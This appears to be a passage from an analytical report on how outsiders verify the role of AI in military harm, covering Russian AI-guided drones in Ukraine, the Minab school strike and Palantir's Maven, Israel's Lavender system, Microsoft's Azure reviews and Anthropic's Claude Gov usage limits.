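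Ukrainian military intelligence also found an Intel wireless adapter in the V2U, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. This does not necessarily contradict the other finding, because such adapters usually have a short range and technicians may use one to load data before launch. But examiners should test what an adapter does before they report that a drone cannot receive commands. The V2U's AI computer also has a use unrelated to choosing targets. Ukrainian intelligence concluded that the drone navigates by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, probably because Ukrainian jamming makes satellite navigation unreliable.

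The evidence is thinner for the MS001, a version of the Shahed attack drone that Ukrainian air defences intercepted in the Sumy region. Major General Vladyslav Klochkov said on LinkedIn that it contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI software, and that it identified targets on its own. Tom's Hardware reported that he ended by complaining about slow Ukrainian procurement and wrote, "We are fighting inertia." He may well have been right about the drone, but he was also arguing for faster spending on Ukraine's own weapons. Investigators cannot tell from the computer's speed, 67 trillion operations per second, which tasks the Russians gave it.

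Examiners can often learn more about where a component came from than about what it did. In August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding another Jetson Orin in a Russian S-71M cruise missile. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the Jetson's markings showed that it was made in March 2025, after Western governments had restricted such exports. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that documents weapons in war zones, does similar tracing, which Kallenborn cites as a model for drone forensics. A manufacturing date can help enforce sanctions, but it can't show who selected the missile's target.

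### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The petrol station attack in Zaporizhzhia is the most thoroughly reported case of a self-targeting drone killing civilians. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), the original New York Times investigation, dates the attack to 6 July 2026. The drone was a Molniya, which resembles a model aeroplane. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men.

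Ukrainian air-defence commanders first suspected autonomy because recovered drones had no antennas and carried Jetson Orin computers. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, adds that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. A group that small could have had a separate pilot for each drone. The lack of antennas and the radio silence would also fit drones flying to stored coordinates or controlled through optical fibres.

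The strongest evidence came from the drone's computer, which was not encrypted. The Ukrainians could view the terrain images the drone used to stay on course. They said they could also see from the code which kinds of objects the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. A drone that only flies to fixed coordinates would not need this code.

It is still unclear whether a person or the software selected the target. A person did if they loaded a photograph of one particular propane tank before launch for the software to match, but the software did if it was set to attack anything it classified as a propane tank. The officials' account suggests that the software made the selection, because they described types of targets. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, was less clear, calling the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality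 to track specific objects".

Outsiders confirmed only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed reporters debris from two unexploded AI-guided drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins. Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. According to Kramer, a forensic team examined debris from the fatal strike and others. Readers have to rely on the Ukrainian officials' account of what the code contained.

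The fatal drone also missed. It hit a wall as it tried to reach the station, so its software may not have selected a tank before it crashed. Kramer writes only that its target was "most likely" propane tanks. The three people died because the drone failed to fly around a building near a place its operators had chosen. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the Nvidia computer the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but that does not show that the software had chosen a target on 6 July.

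Russia could also argue that its operators chose the target when they picked the station. Under the GGE Chair's distinction, a single station's tanks might count as a specific group of targets rather than just a class. But the GGE's characterisation depends on capability, so it would still cover a drone that can search for any propane tank.

Two years earlier, Ukraine may have used a more clearly autonomous weapon. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. The manufacturer made the claim public only in June 2026, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still added "if confirmed" in August.

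### Getting evidence from the wreckage

A warhead that explodes as intended can destroy the computer that guided it. Kallenborn notes that military drones may also have a self-destruct function. The best-preserved evidence therefore tends to come from drones that failed, and investigators have to assume that the one that exploded had the same software. That assumption is reasonable for a batch of drones without receivers that flew in the same attack, but much weaker for a model like the Kargu-2, because a crew can change the mode before each flight.

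Encryption can hide the evidence even if the computer survives. Investigators could still look for antennas and trace serial numbers, but they could not read the target list, the terrain images or the chosen mode. Kallenborn points out that examiners often know a commercial drone's components and software in advance, but not a military drone's. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine could read the code because the Russians had left it unencrypted, and Russia now has a good reason to encrypt the next version.

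Humanitarian organisations also have to find out who has held the wreckage since the attack. In Libya in May 2020, government-allied forces captured a nearly intact Pantsir air-defence system at the Watiyah air base. According to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, an armed group took it to the town of Zuwarah, and it was then moved to an airport in Tripoli under Turkish protection. The United States later acquired it through a programme for studying foreign weapons and took it out of the country. When the Panel asked about this, the United States replied without giving any relevant information. The Pantsir was not an autonomous drone, but a captured drone could just as easily be taken to a foreign laboratory where outside investigators could not examine it.

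To make a later examination credible, the first people on the scene should photograph the wreckage where it lies and record each time it changes hands. They should also copy any memory and calculate a hash of the copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. A laboratory in a neutral country could then check its own copy against the hash. The check would reveal changes made after the first copy, but not before it.

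Ukraine has an interest in what it finds. It wants air defences from its allies and tighter controls on the sale of components to Russia. It is also testing target-selecting systems in Crimea, as its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told The New York Times. Ukrainian engineers may want to copy a captured drone or learn how to deceive it, and they could lose that advantage if they published everything they learned.

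All of this makes confirmation from someone with different interests more valuable, though it does not make the Ukrainian findings false. Nvidia confirmed what the photographs showed, even though it had no commercial reason to want its product linked to three deaths. It told Kramer that it does not sell the computer in Russia, although resellers offer it widely. For a comparable check on the code, the Ukrainians would have to give a copy to independent specialists, perhaps on condition that the specialists publish only their conclusions about how the drone selects targets.

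### What the user knew and intended

Even if independent specialists confirmed that a drone's software had selected the target, this would not prove that anyone had committed a war crime. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin explain this in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

A prosecutor has to prove the accused's state of mind as well as the act. People who use an autonomous weapon could be criminally responsible if they intend to attack civilians, or if they know it will cause disproportionate civilian harm. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. Bo and colleagues add that neglecting precautions is not in itself a crime under international law. A commander who sent a poorly tested drone over a city might therefore break international humanitarian law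 without committing a recognised war crime.

A state can be responsible for what its agents did even if no court convicts any of them, but investigators still have to distinguish a breach of the law from an accident. A design defect, a crew's malice and years of careless testing could all cause the same damage. Bo and colleagues warn that technical complexity makes these causes harder to tell apart. With machine learning, even someone who has the software may see the inputs and outputs without understanding why the system produced those outputs.

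There is disagreement about whether autonomous weapons conceal their users' intentions. One view is that the harm may originate in code so complex that nobody can trace it to a person's intent. The opposing view is that users express their intent when they program the weapon to attack a certain kind of target, which makes it easier to link the decision to the result.

The Zaporizhzhia drone offers some support for the second view. Somebody trained its software to recognise propane tanks, and somebody sent it to a petrol station. This is good evidence of what they wanted to hit, perhaps better than investigators would have had from a piloted drone whose operator said nothing. But it doesn't show whether those people believed the station was supplying the Russian army's opponents, which could have made it a military objective, or whether they knew the drone might hit a nearby building.

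To answer these questions, investigators would need orders, test results and training records. Bo and colleagues suggest examining what information users received, for example in weapon manuals. If the manual warned that the drone often failed to avoid buildings, and the officer who ordered the attack had read it, those two facts would be better evidence of what he knew than a complete copy of the code. A clear division of duties would also help, because investigators could see who was supposed to check for civilians before launch.

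The state that used the weapon normally holds these records. Bo and colleagues note that outside investigators depend on its willingness to share them, unless they act under a binding Security Council decision. Even then, states may not cooperate fully. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which worked for the Security Council, reported that Jordan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates had answered its questions about arms supplies without detail or not at all. It found that all three had repeatedly failed to comply with a Security Council resolution.

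The United States and Britain have argued in the GGE that autonomous weapons could make investigations easier because they can record what they do. Bo and colleagues agree that digital logs could help, but ask whether outside investigators would get the same logs as a state's own. If only the armed force can read the logs, they will improve only internal investigations, in which critics already say military sources are trusted over civilian ones.

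Bo and colleagues also expect that violations involving autonomous weapons may often result from several people's failures. For example, a tester might skip testing in built-up areas, a senior officer might approve the drone anyway, and the crew might never hear about either decision. A criminal investigation of the crew could then end without charges. An administrative investigation can look at faults that are not crimes, so it would be more likely to find the missing test.

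## What did outsiders establish about the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, the United States hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. An internal Pentagon inquiry reportedly found a similar series of failures behind the strike, but the Pentagon has not published the report.

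The missile that hit the school was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that flies to a target people have chosen, and the strike is not known to have involved an autonomous weapon. The AI was in the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir. The strike is still a useful test of scrutiny without access, because outsiders wanted to know what role software had played in it but could not see the software or its logs. Within about two weeks, they had good evidence of what hit the school and what the building was. Most of what they know about Maven's role comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists.

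### What the images and fragments showed

Amnesty International could not visit the site, and an internet blackout made it hard to reach witnesses. It worked from satellite images, online videos and two people in touch with sources close to the school (*Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school*, 2026). A satellite image from 10.23 a.m. local time shows no visible damage to the school or the neighbouring compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). By 11.49 someone had posted a video of thick smoke rising from the direction of the compound. The provincial governor said the school was struck at 10.45, which falls between those two times.

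Older images show that in October 2013 the building stood inside the perimeter of the compound, which belongs to a naval missile brigade. By October 2016, new walls separated it from the base, two guard posts had gone, and the school premises had three gated entrances of their own. Images from 2017 and 2018 show painted walls and grounds like those of other schools in the area, and two images taken on school days between 2023 and 2025 show people outside the entrances. Amnesty could not find out when the building became a school. A representative of Iranian teachers' unions told Amnesty that the building had once been the compound's command headquarters.

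The images also helped rule out a stray missile. At least 12 structures in the compound were damaged or destroyed, and the nearest targeted one was about 74 metres from the school. The school's roof had collapsed in flat layers, which Amnesty took as evidence of a strike from above. A guided missile is unlikely to miss by 74 metres and land squarely on another building.

The evidence about the type of missile was less direct. On 8 March an Iranian state news agency published a video of a missile hitting the compound, and Amnesty concluded from the missile's wings and large squared fins that it was very likely a Tomahawk. The next day Iran's state broadcaster published photographs of fragments it said came from the missile that hit the school. According to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, the fragments were marked with the names of US weapons companies, a Pentagon contract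 number and the words "Made in USA".

Amnesty was more cautious. The missile in the video did not hit the school, and Amnesty could not verify that the same type of missile did. Iran controlled the site and had an obvious interest in the result, as Ukraine did with the drone wreckage it collected.

American officials unintentionally provided some of the missing evidence. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed on 2 March that the US Navy had fired Tomahawks in southern Iran on the day of the attack. Two days later he showed reporters a map of American and Israeli strikes that included Minab. Iran does not have Tomahawks, as Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* points out. Together these facts were strong evidence that the United States was responsible, though President Trump said on 9 March that "Iran or somebody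 else" was.

Accounts still differ on how many missiles hit the school. Common Dreams describes three strikes, the second and third meant to kill survivors and rescuers. American officials later told Bloomberg that two Tomahawks hit the building and its grounds. Satellite images may help investigators count the impacts, but they cannot show whether anyone aimed a second missile at rescuers.

### Why the death tolls differ

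Iranian authorities first reported 168 deaths, and Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* (2026) repeated this figure on 16 March. In early April the general prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156, and Amnesty International changed its text to match. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the prosecutor's breakdown: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic.

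The early figures were less consistent. On 3 March the Iranian judiciary's news agency announced that at least 110 schoolchildren had died, but its breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120. A month later the prosecutor also counted 120 pupils, but listed 73 boys and 47 girls. Officials may have corrected mistaken identifications. The explosion had torn some bodies apart, and rescuers were still digging through the rubble when the first numbers came out.

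Journalists also caused some confusion about the death toll. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) reported 168 dead students and 14 dead teachers, although the Iranian figure of 168 included everyone killed. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) still used the higher toll on 24 March. Bloomberg counts at least 123 children and the prosecutor 120 pupils, possibly because not every child who died was a pupil.

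All these counts depend heavily on the Iranian authorities, who, according to Amnesty, forced some bereaved families to take part in a state funeral and filmed injured children for propaganda. This is a good reason to want an independent count, but it does not show that the toll is inflated, and the official figure went down by 12. There has been no final accounting, according to an Associated Press report that Gulf News carried as *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

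### What officials told journalists about the causes

Evidence from the site could not show why the United States had chosen the building. The same missile could have been sent to the same coordinates because a record was outdated, because software misread an image, or because a commander chose the target knowing it was a school.

The first explanations came from leaks. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A week later ARY News relayed a New York Times report that US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. ARY News wrongly reported that the Pentagon had "accepted responsibility". Unnamed people had described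 preliminary findings, and the government had still not publicly accepted responsibility by October.

Bloomberg published a much fuller account in September, which the Los Angeles Times reprinted as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its main sources, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, said no single catastrophic decision had caused the strike and described several missed chances to prevent it.

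One chance to correct the error came in 2019, when an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed. The analyst recorded the change in a system that was not connected to the main US military intelligence database, which informs targeting. The main database went on listing the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility for almost seven more years.

Planners had little time to find the mistake before the opening attack. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express, in an explainer based largely on Bloomberg's reporting, adds that negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, so planners had to assess and approve these targets within days.

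Maven let them work at this speed. It combines more than 150 data inputs, and staff can use it to plan and coordinate operations, including choosing targets. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess whether each served the operation's aims. People involved in the inquiry said Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. They also said some Centcom staff relied on it too much, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this.

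The last missed chance involved the staff whose job was to prevent civilian deaths. The Biden administration had expanded the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the department cut several of these teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in all, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one.

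No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site, which the officials blamed on the cuts and on a decision to leave these teams out of planning. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. They included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, which might have led someone to look at a recent image of the playground. However, the officials were unsure whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

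Even if commanders had asked for a review, one person could not have done much of it. Assuming, for illustration, that each target took ten minutes, one reviewer would need about 167 hours to check 1,000 targets. Ten reviewers would need about 17 hours each, which is just possible in a few days.

Outside evidence supports only part of this account. The officials had seen evidence that outsiders had not, but they spoke anonymously, faced limits on what they could share, and published no documents. Satellite images confirm that the site had changed long before the attack, and the New York Times had heard about outdated data six months earlier. Nobody outside the government has comparable evidence about how staff relied on Maven. Many news outlets, including Zee News and The New Indian Express, have repeated the claim, but they took it from Bloomberg, so their reports do not corroborate one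 another.

### What part did Maven play?

Palantir denies that its software caused the mistake. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence points to a software fault. Palantir has a commercial interest in denying fault, but its denial fits what the officials said about the database, which was wrong years before anyone loaded the target into Maven. Its point about the lack of evidence is weaker, because the best evidence of a software fault would be in logs that outsiders cannot see.

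Former officials have also blamed people, not AI. People did leave the record uncorrected, set the pace of the attack and cut the civilian-harm staff. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, has said that humans make the final decision on what to attack, and The New Indian Express notes that no available reporting establishes that an AI system decided to strike the school. But people also decided to put Maven at the centre of targeting, and their responsibility does not show that the software was suitable for the way they used it.

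Maven might only have displayed the wrong classification, in which case planners using a printed list could have made the same mistake. Or it might have given the school a higher priority as a target. The Washington Post reported in March that the system was generating and prioritising targets in the Iran campaign. According to Bloomberg, the Minab site was entered into Maven with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Neither report establishes whether software or a person made that recommendation.

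The officials' account best supports a third possibility, that staff skipped checks because they thought Maven was doing them. This could have happened without any fault in the code. Target lists passed through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and confidence in the military classification reportedly stayed high throughout. If each reviewer assumed that someone else, or the software, had checked the age of the intelligence, adding another reviewer would have made little difference.

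Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract's terms. An auditor could check Maven's manuals and training material to see what users were told. If the material included a warning that the system did not look for outdated intelligence, the fault would lie mainly with the staff and their commanders. If a demonstration had suggested that it did, Palantir would bear more responsibility. The company may have had a chance to notice what users expected, because it employs several former senior officers, some of whom work at Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running.

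Palantir has since added functions to Maven that review the underlying intelligence again and flag inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. The additions suggest that the earlier version lacked such a check or had a weaker one, but they do not prove that it was defective. American courts generally do not accept later repairs as proof of an earlier defect, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs.

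With black-box access, an auditor could load the old record of the Minab site into the version of Maven that Centcom used in February and see whether any warning appeared. The auditor could then check the logs to see how high the system had ranked the site, whether the screen gave the date of the last image, how long each reviewer looked, and whether anyone opened a recent picture. None of this is public. It is also unclear whether Maven's 150 inputs included the system that held the analyst's 2019 note.

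### The United Nations findings

On 4 March, the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a group of experts set up by the UN Human Rights Council in 2022, expressed deep shock at the strike (Le Poidevin, 2026). It published its findings on 17 September. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had carried out an indiscriminate attack on the school, which is a war crime. The mission found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian, found no evidence of military use, and concluded that the building was the intended point of impact.

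"Reasonable grounds to believe" is the usual standard for UN investigative bodies, as the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran stated in an earlier report. It is well below the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. SABC News' *US may have committed 'war crimes' in Iran* explains that the allegation has a credible basis under this standard and warrants further investigation. The 18-page report is not binding, but prosecutors could eventually use its evidence in international courts, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

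The hardest part of the mission's case to prove is what the Americans knew. The mission found that they had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that they were reckless rather than merely negligent because they were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". That awareness is harder to show if reviewers were as confident in the military classification as Bloomberg's sources said. Senior commanders might have been aware of the risk more generally, since they had approved a very fast campaign and left out the civilian-harm staff. The Pentagon's interviews with those involved would help settle the question. The law on recklessness is also unsettled, so a court might accept all the mission's facts and still acquit.

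The mission and Bloomberg's sources also describe the intelligence differently. According to the mission, the United States relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not verify it adequately. Bloomberg's sources described an old classification that nobody had corrected. Both accounts could be true. If the building was once the headquarters, as the union representative told Amnesty, planners with an outdated record might easily have believed a report that a commander was inside. But this is speculation until someone publishes the target file.

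Amnesty reached a similar legal conclusion in March, finding that US forces had failed to take feasible precautions. It also criticised Iran for placing a school next to a military base, because a government must keep civilians away from military objectives where it can. The school's location did not remove its legal protection.

The mission reached the same conclusion about a second American attack that day, on a sports centre in the city of Lamerd. The Associated Press reports 22 dead there and at least 178 in the two attacks combined, which implies at least 156 in Minab, the same as the prosecutor's figure. Centcom has denied striking Lamerd that day.

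The White House replied that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only the Iranian government had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the administration had withdrawn from the Council. As quoted by Gulf News, neither offered another explanation for the strike on the school.

### When each fact became public

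Outsiders and early leaks had established the main facts about the missile and the building by mid-March. The detailed account of Maven and the missing civilian-harm review did not become public until September.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 March | The US Navy had fired Tomahawks in southern Iran, and American or Israeli forces had struck Minab | Pentagon press briefings |
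| 5 March | US forces were likely responsible for the school strike | An initial military inquiry, through Reuters |
| 8–9 March | A missile, very likely a Tomahawk, had hit the compound; photographs of missile fragments | Iranian state media |
| By 12 March | Centcom had used outdated intelligence; a barrier had separated the school from the base since 2016 | People briefed on the inquiry, and satellite images |
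| 16 March | The school took a direct hit, as did 12 structures in the compound | Amnesty International |
| March | Maven was generating and prioritising targets in Iran | The Washington Post |
| Early April | The final Iranian toll was 156 | The prosecutor in Minab |
| June | An analyst had noted changes to the site in 2019 | Bloomberg |
| 17 September | There were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime | The UN mission |
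| About 21 September | Staff had relied too much on Maven, and no civilian-harm team had reviewed the site | Officials involved in the inquiry, through Bloomberg |

On 10 March, the White House said the Pentagon would release a full report. In May, Cooper told Congress he was committed to transparency. The inquiry was in its final stages by 19 June, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). On 13 July, a group of Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week. The next day, Trump told Fox News he doubted anyone would ever be able to establish what had happened. CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

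In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told Pentagon staff the report would not be published until after the 3 November congressional elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* quotes Mark Esper, defence secretary in Trump's first term, as saying the department should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them. An election is not a security reason to delay the report, though details of targeting methods might justify redactions.

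There appears to have been no official release by 4 December 2026, more than nine months after the strike. The US military published a redacted report on the 2015 Kunduz hospital attack about seven months after it happened.

Congress may force some disclosure. The Senate's draft defence bill contains language meant to compel the release of the Minab report and other investigations of civilian harm. The House committee's narrower version requires the Pentagon to give the report to the committee, not the public, within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could delay even that by continuing to call the investigation unfinished.

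## What do leaks and suppliers reveal?

Most of what outsiders know about Maven's part in the Minab strike came from anonymous officials, while Palantir, which makes Maven, denied any fault. Insiders and suppliers have revealed more about two systems that the Israeli military used in Gaza, and a court case in the United States has shown how little a supplier may know about its customer. None of these cases is known to involve an autonomous weapon in the field, but outsiders would probably depend on the same kinds of people to learn about one.

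### The officers who described Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an article for the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, described an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants. Officers still authorised each bombing, so Lavender is a decision-support system. +972 Magazine reported that the army relied on Lavender almost completely in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, and that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and their homes, for possible air strikes.

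The six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalists had all served during the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets, according to a reprint by Progressive Hub. They said that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why the system had chosen someone or examining the raw intelligence. One officer, quoted by Longreads (2024), said that staff often acted only as a "rubber stamp", and described normally spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man.

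The officers also said that, about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that about 90 per cent had links to Hamas. If the same rate applied to all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700. The 20-second check would have caught few of these mistakes, because it could reveal that a target was a woman but not that a man had no links to Hamas.

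What the staff counted as correct is a bigger problem with this figure than the size of the sample. With 300 selections, the true rate would probably lie between 86 and 93 per cent. But one officer said the developers had trained Lavender partly on data about employees of Gaza's internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff used an equally broad definition of a militant, they may have counted a civil servant who took no part in the fighting as a correct identification. The figure also leaves out the relatives and neighbours who died when the army bombed a correctly identified man at home.

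### What the army denied

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Some of this is compatible with the officers' account. An army's written rules can require independent examination while its staff, short of time, approve whatever the computer proposes. The officers and the army mainly disagree about whether the examinations took place, and an outsider would need the approval records to settle that.

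Other evidence indicates that Israeli intelligence wanted such a system and built something similar. Abraham cites a 2021 book by "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom the journalists identified as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The book proposed a machine to overcome the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. In February 2023, another officer from the unit gave a talk at Tel Aviv University about a machine-learning tool that finds new suspects by comparing people with known militants. This is hard to reconcile with a flat denial that the army uses AI to identify operatives. According to Fortune, the Associated Press later reported that the military checks intercepted communications against its own AI-enabled targeting systems.

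None of this confirms the 20-second checks or the 10 per cent error rate. The Guardian also published the officers' accounts, but +972 had shared them with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024), so both publications relied on the same six witnesses.

### Why testimony is useful and hard to test

Testimony can reveal that an officer looked at a target for 20 seconds, or that a superior had told staff they could skip the raw intelligence. Investigators cannot learn these facts from the rubble of a bombed house, though they can learn what kind of bomb hit it. The facts matter legally because attackers must do what is feasible to verify a target. Testimony can also reveal that staff did not follow their manuals, which an auditor would miss even with access to all of them.

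But the 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of their own habits. With the system's logs, an auditor could measure the review time for every target and see whether it lengthened after the first weeks. The six officers may also differ from colleagues who stayed silent, since people troubled by what they saw are more likely to talk. An officer who approved a strike that killed a family might find it easier to blame the software, or the commander who ordered its use.

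Journalists can reduce these risks by confirming where each source served and interviewing the sources separately. Readers can't repeat these checks, because a date, unit or target that would let them test a story might also identify its source.

Sources have good reason to stay anonymous. In 2011, an Israeli court sentenced Anat Kamm, a former soldier, to four and a half years in prison for passing classified military documents to a Haaretz journalist. The Supreme Court later cut her sentence by a year. In the United States, former Air Force analyst Daniel Hale was sentenced to 45 months in prison in 2021 for leaking documents about drone strikes.

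### What Microsoft could not see

A supplier can consult its own records, but this may not be a safer way to find out what an army does. Microsoft reviewed its work for Israel's defence ministry twice in 2025 and reached different results.

Microsoft's first review followed an Associated Press investigation, which found that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products rose nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to SecurityWeek, the AP reported that internal Microsoft data linked several subscriptions to Azure, the company's cloud platform, to Unit 8200. On 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. The company said they had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service.

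Microsoft acknowledged in the same statement that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers and devices. It also could not see what the ministry did on a government cloud supplied by other companies, and its reviews covered neither. Microsoft also said that armed forces typically use their own software, or that of defence suppliers, for surveillance and military operations. Readers can therefore learn little from its finding of "no evidence" about the places where targeting software was most likely to run.

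On 6 August, The Guardian, +972 and Local Call published an investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence (Tech Times, *Microsoft Removes Israel General Manager*, 2026). The outlets reported that Unit 8200 had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate area of Azure since 2022, mostly on servers in the Netherlands. Intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes.

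The best-known figure from this investigation, 200 million hours of audio, is uncertain. It comes from converting 11,500 terabytes of stored data into hours at about 58 megabytes per hour, a common rate for music files. Phone call recordings can take up much less space, so the same storage could hold many more hours. But The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* notes that it was unclear whether all the data belonged to Unit 8200.

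Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, saying the newspaper had made "additional and precise allegations". On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had found evidence supporting elements of the report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. He announced that Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

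The reviewers had read financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but had never opened the ministry's files. This limit differed from the one in May. The data was on Microsoft's own servers, and the company chose not to look because it had promised its customers privacy. There is a good reason for that promise, which hospitals and newspapers also rely on. However, it meant that the reviewers could confirm how much storage the ministry used, but not what was in it. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

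Microsoft published its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in June 2026, and the findings were unchanged. The claim that matters most to humanitarian organisations, that officers used the calls to choose targets for air strikes, still depends on the journalists' sources.

### Why the first review missed it

Some Microsoft employees knew much more than its headquarters did. The August investigation found that staff had worked closely with the Israeli military, some of them daily, to build the security for the separate area, according to TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services*. In May 2026, the head of Microsoft Israel and several governance managers left. Tech Times reports that an internal investigation had found they were not fully open with headquarters about how Israeli defence customers used Azure. The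 first review had cleared the company "partly because those who knew most told the least", according to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, an analysis by the Institute for Human Rights and Business.

The Decoder points out that Microsoft's final report does not mention these departures. In the report, the company does promise to review how it manages security clearances in some countries outside the United States. Employees with a clearance from a foreign government may know how an army is using a product but be forbidden to tell headquarters, so asking them may not help.

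Microsoft also promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, further reviews when a conflict or project changes, and clearer guidance for staff. Employees can now report concerns anonymously through an internal portal. The portal might have brought the surveillance project to light earlier, but it doesn't protect employees who go to a newspaper. None of the promised changes gives Microsoft a right to inspect what a military customer stores.

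When Microsoft disabled the services, it stopped contributing to the project but probably did not end it. Microsoft's final report cites press accounts that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor. If the ministry did so, Microsoft would no longer have new billing records to show whether the archive was still growing.

### Could Anthropic check its contract?

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, tried to set limits on their use before a dispute arose. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir, and a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The usage policy for Claude Gov prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to Judge Rita Lin's March 2026 *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* in the U.S. District Court for the Northern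 District of California.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to all but those two. It told the court that, judging from Claude's training and tests, the model could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Suppliers seldom say this publicly about their own products, but the statement was a general judgement without an error rate that outsiders could check.

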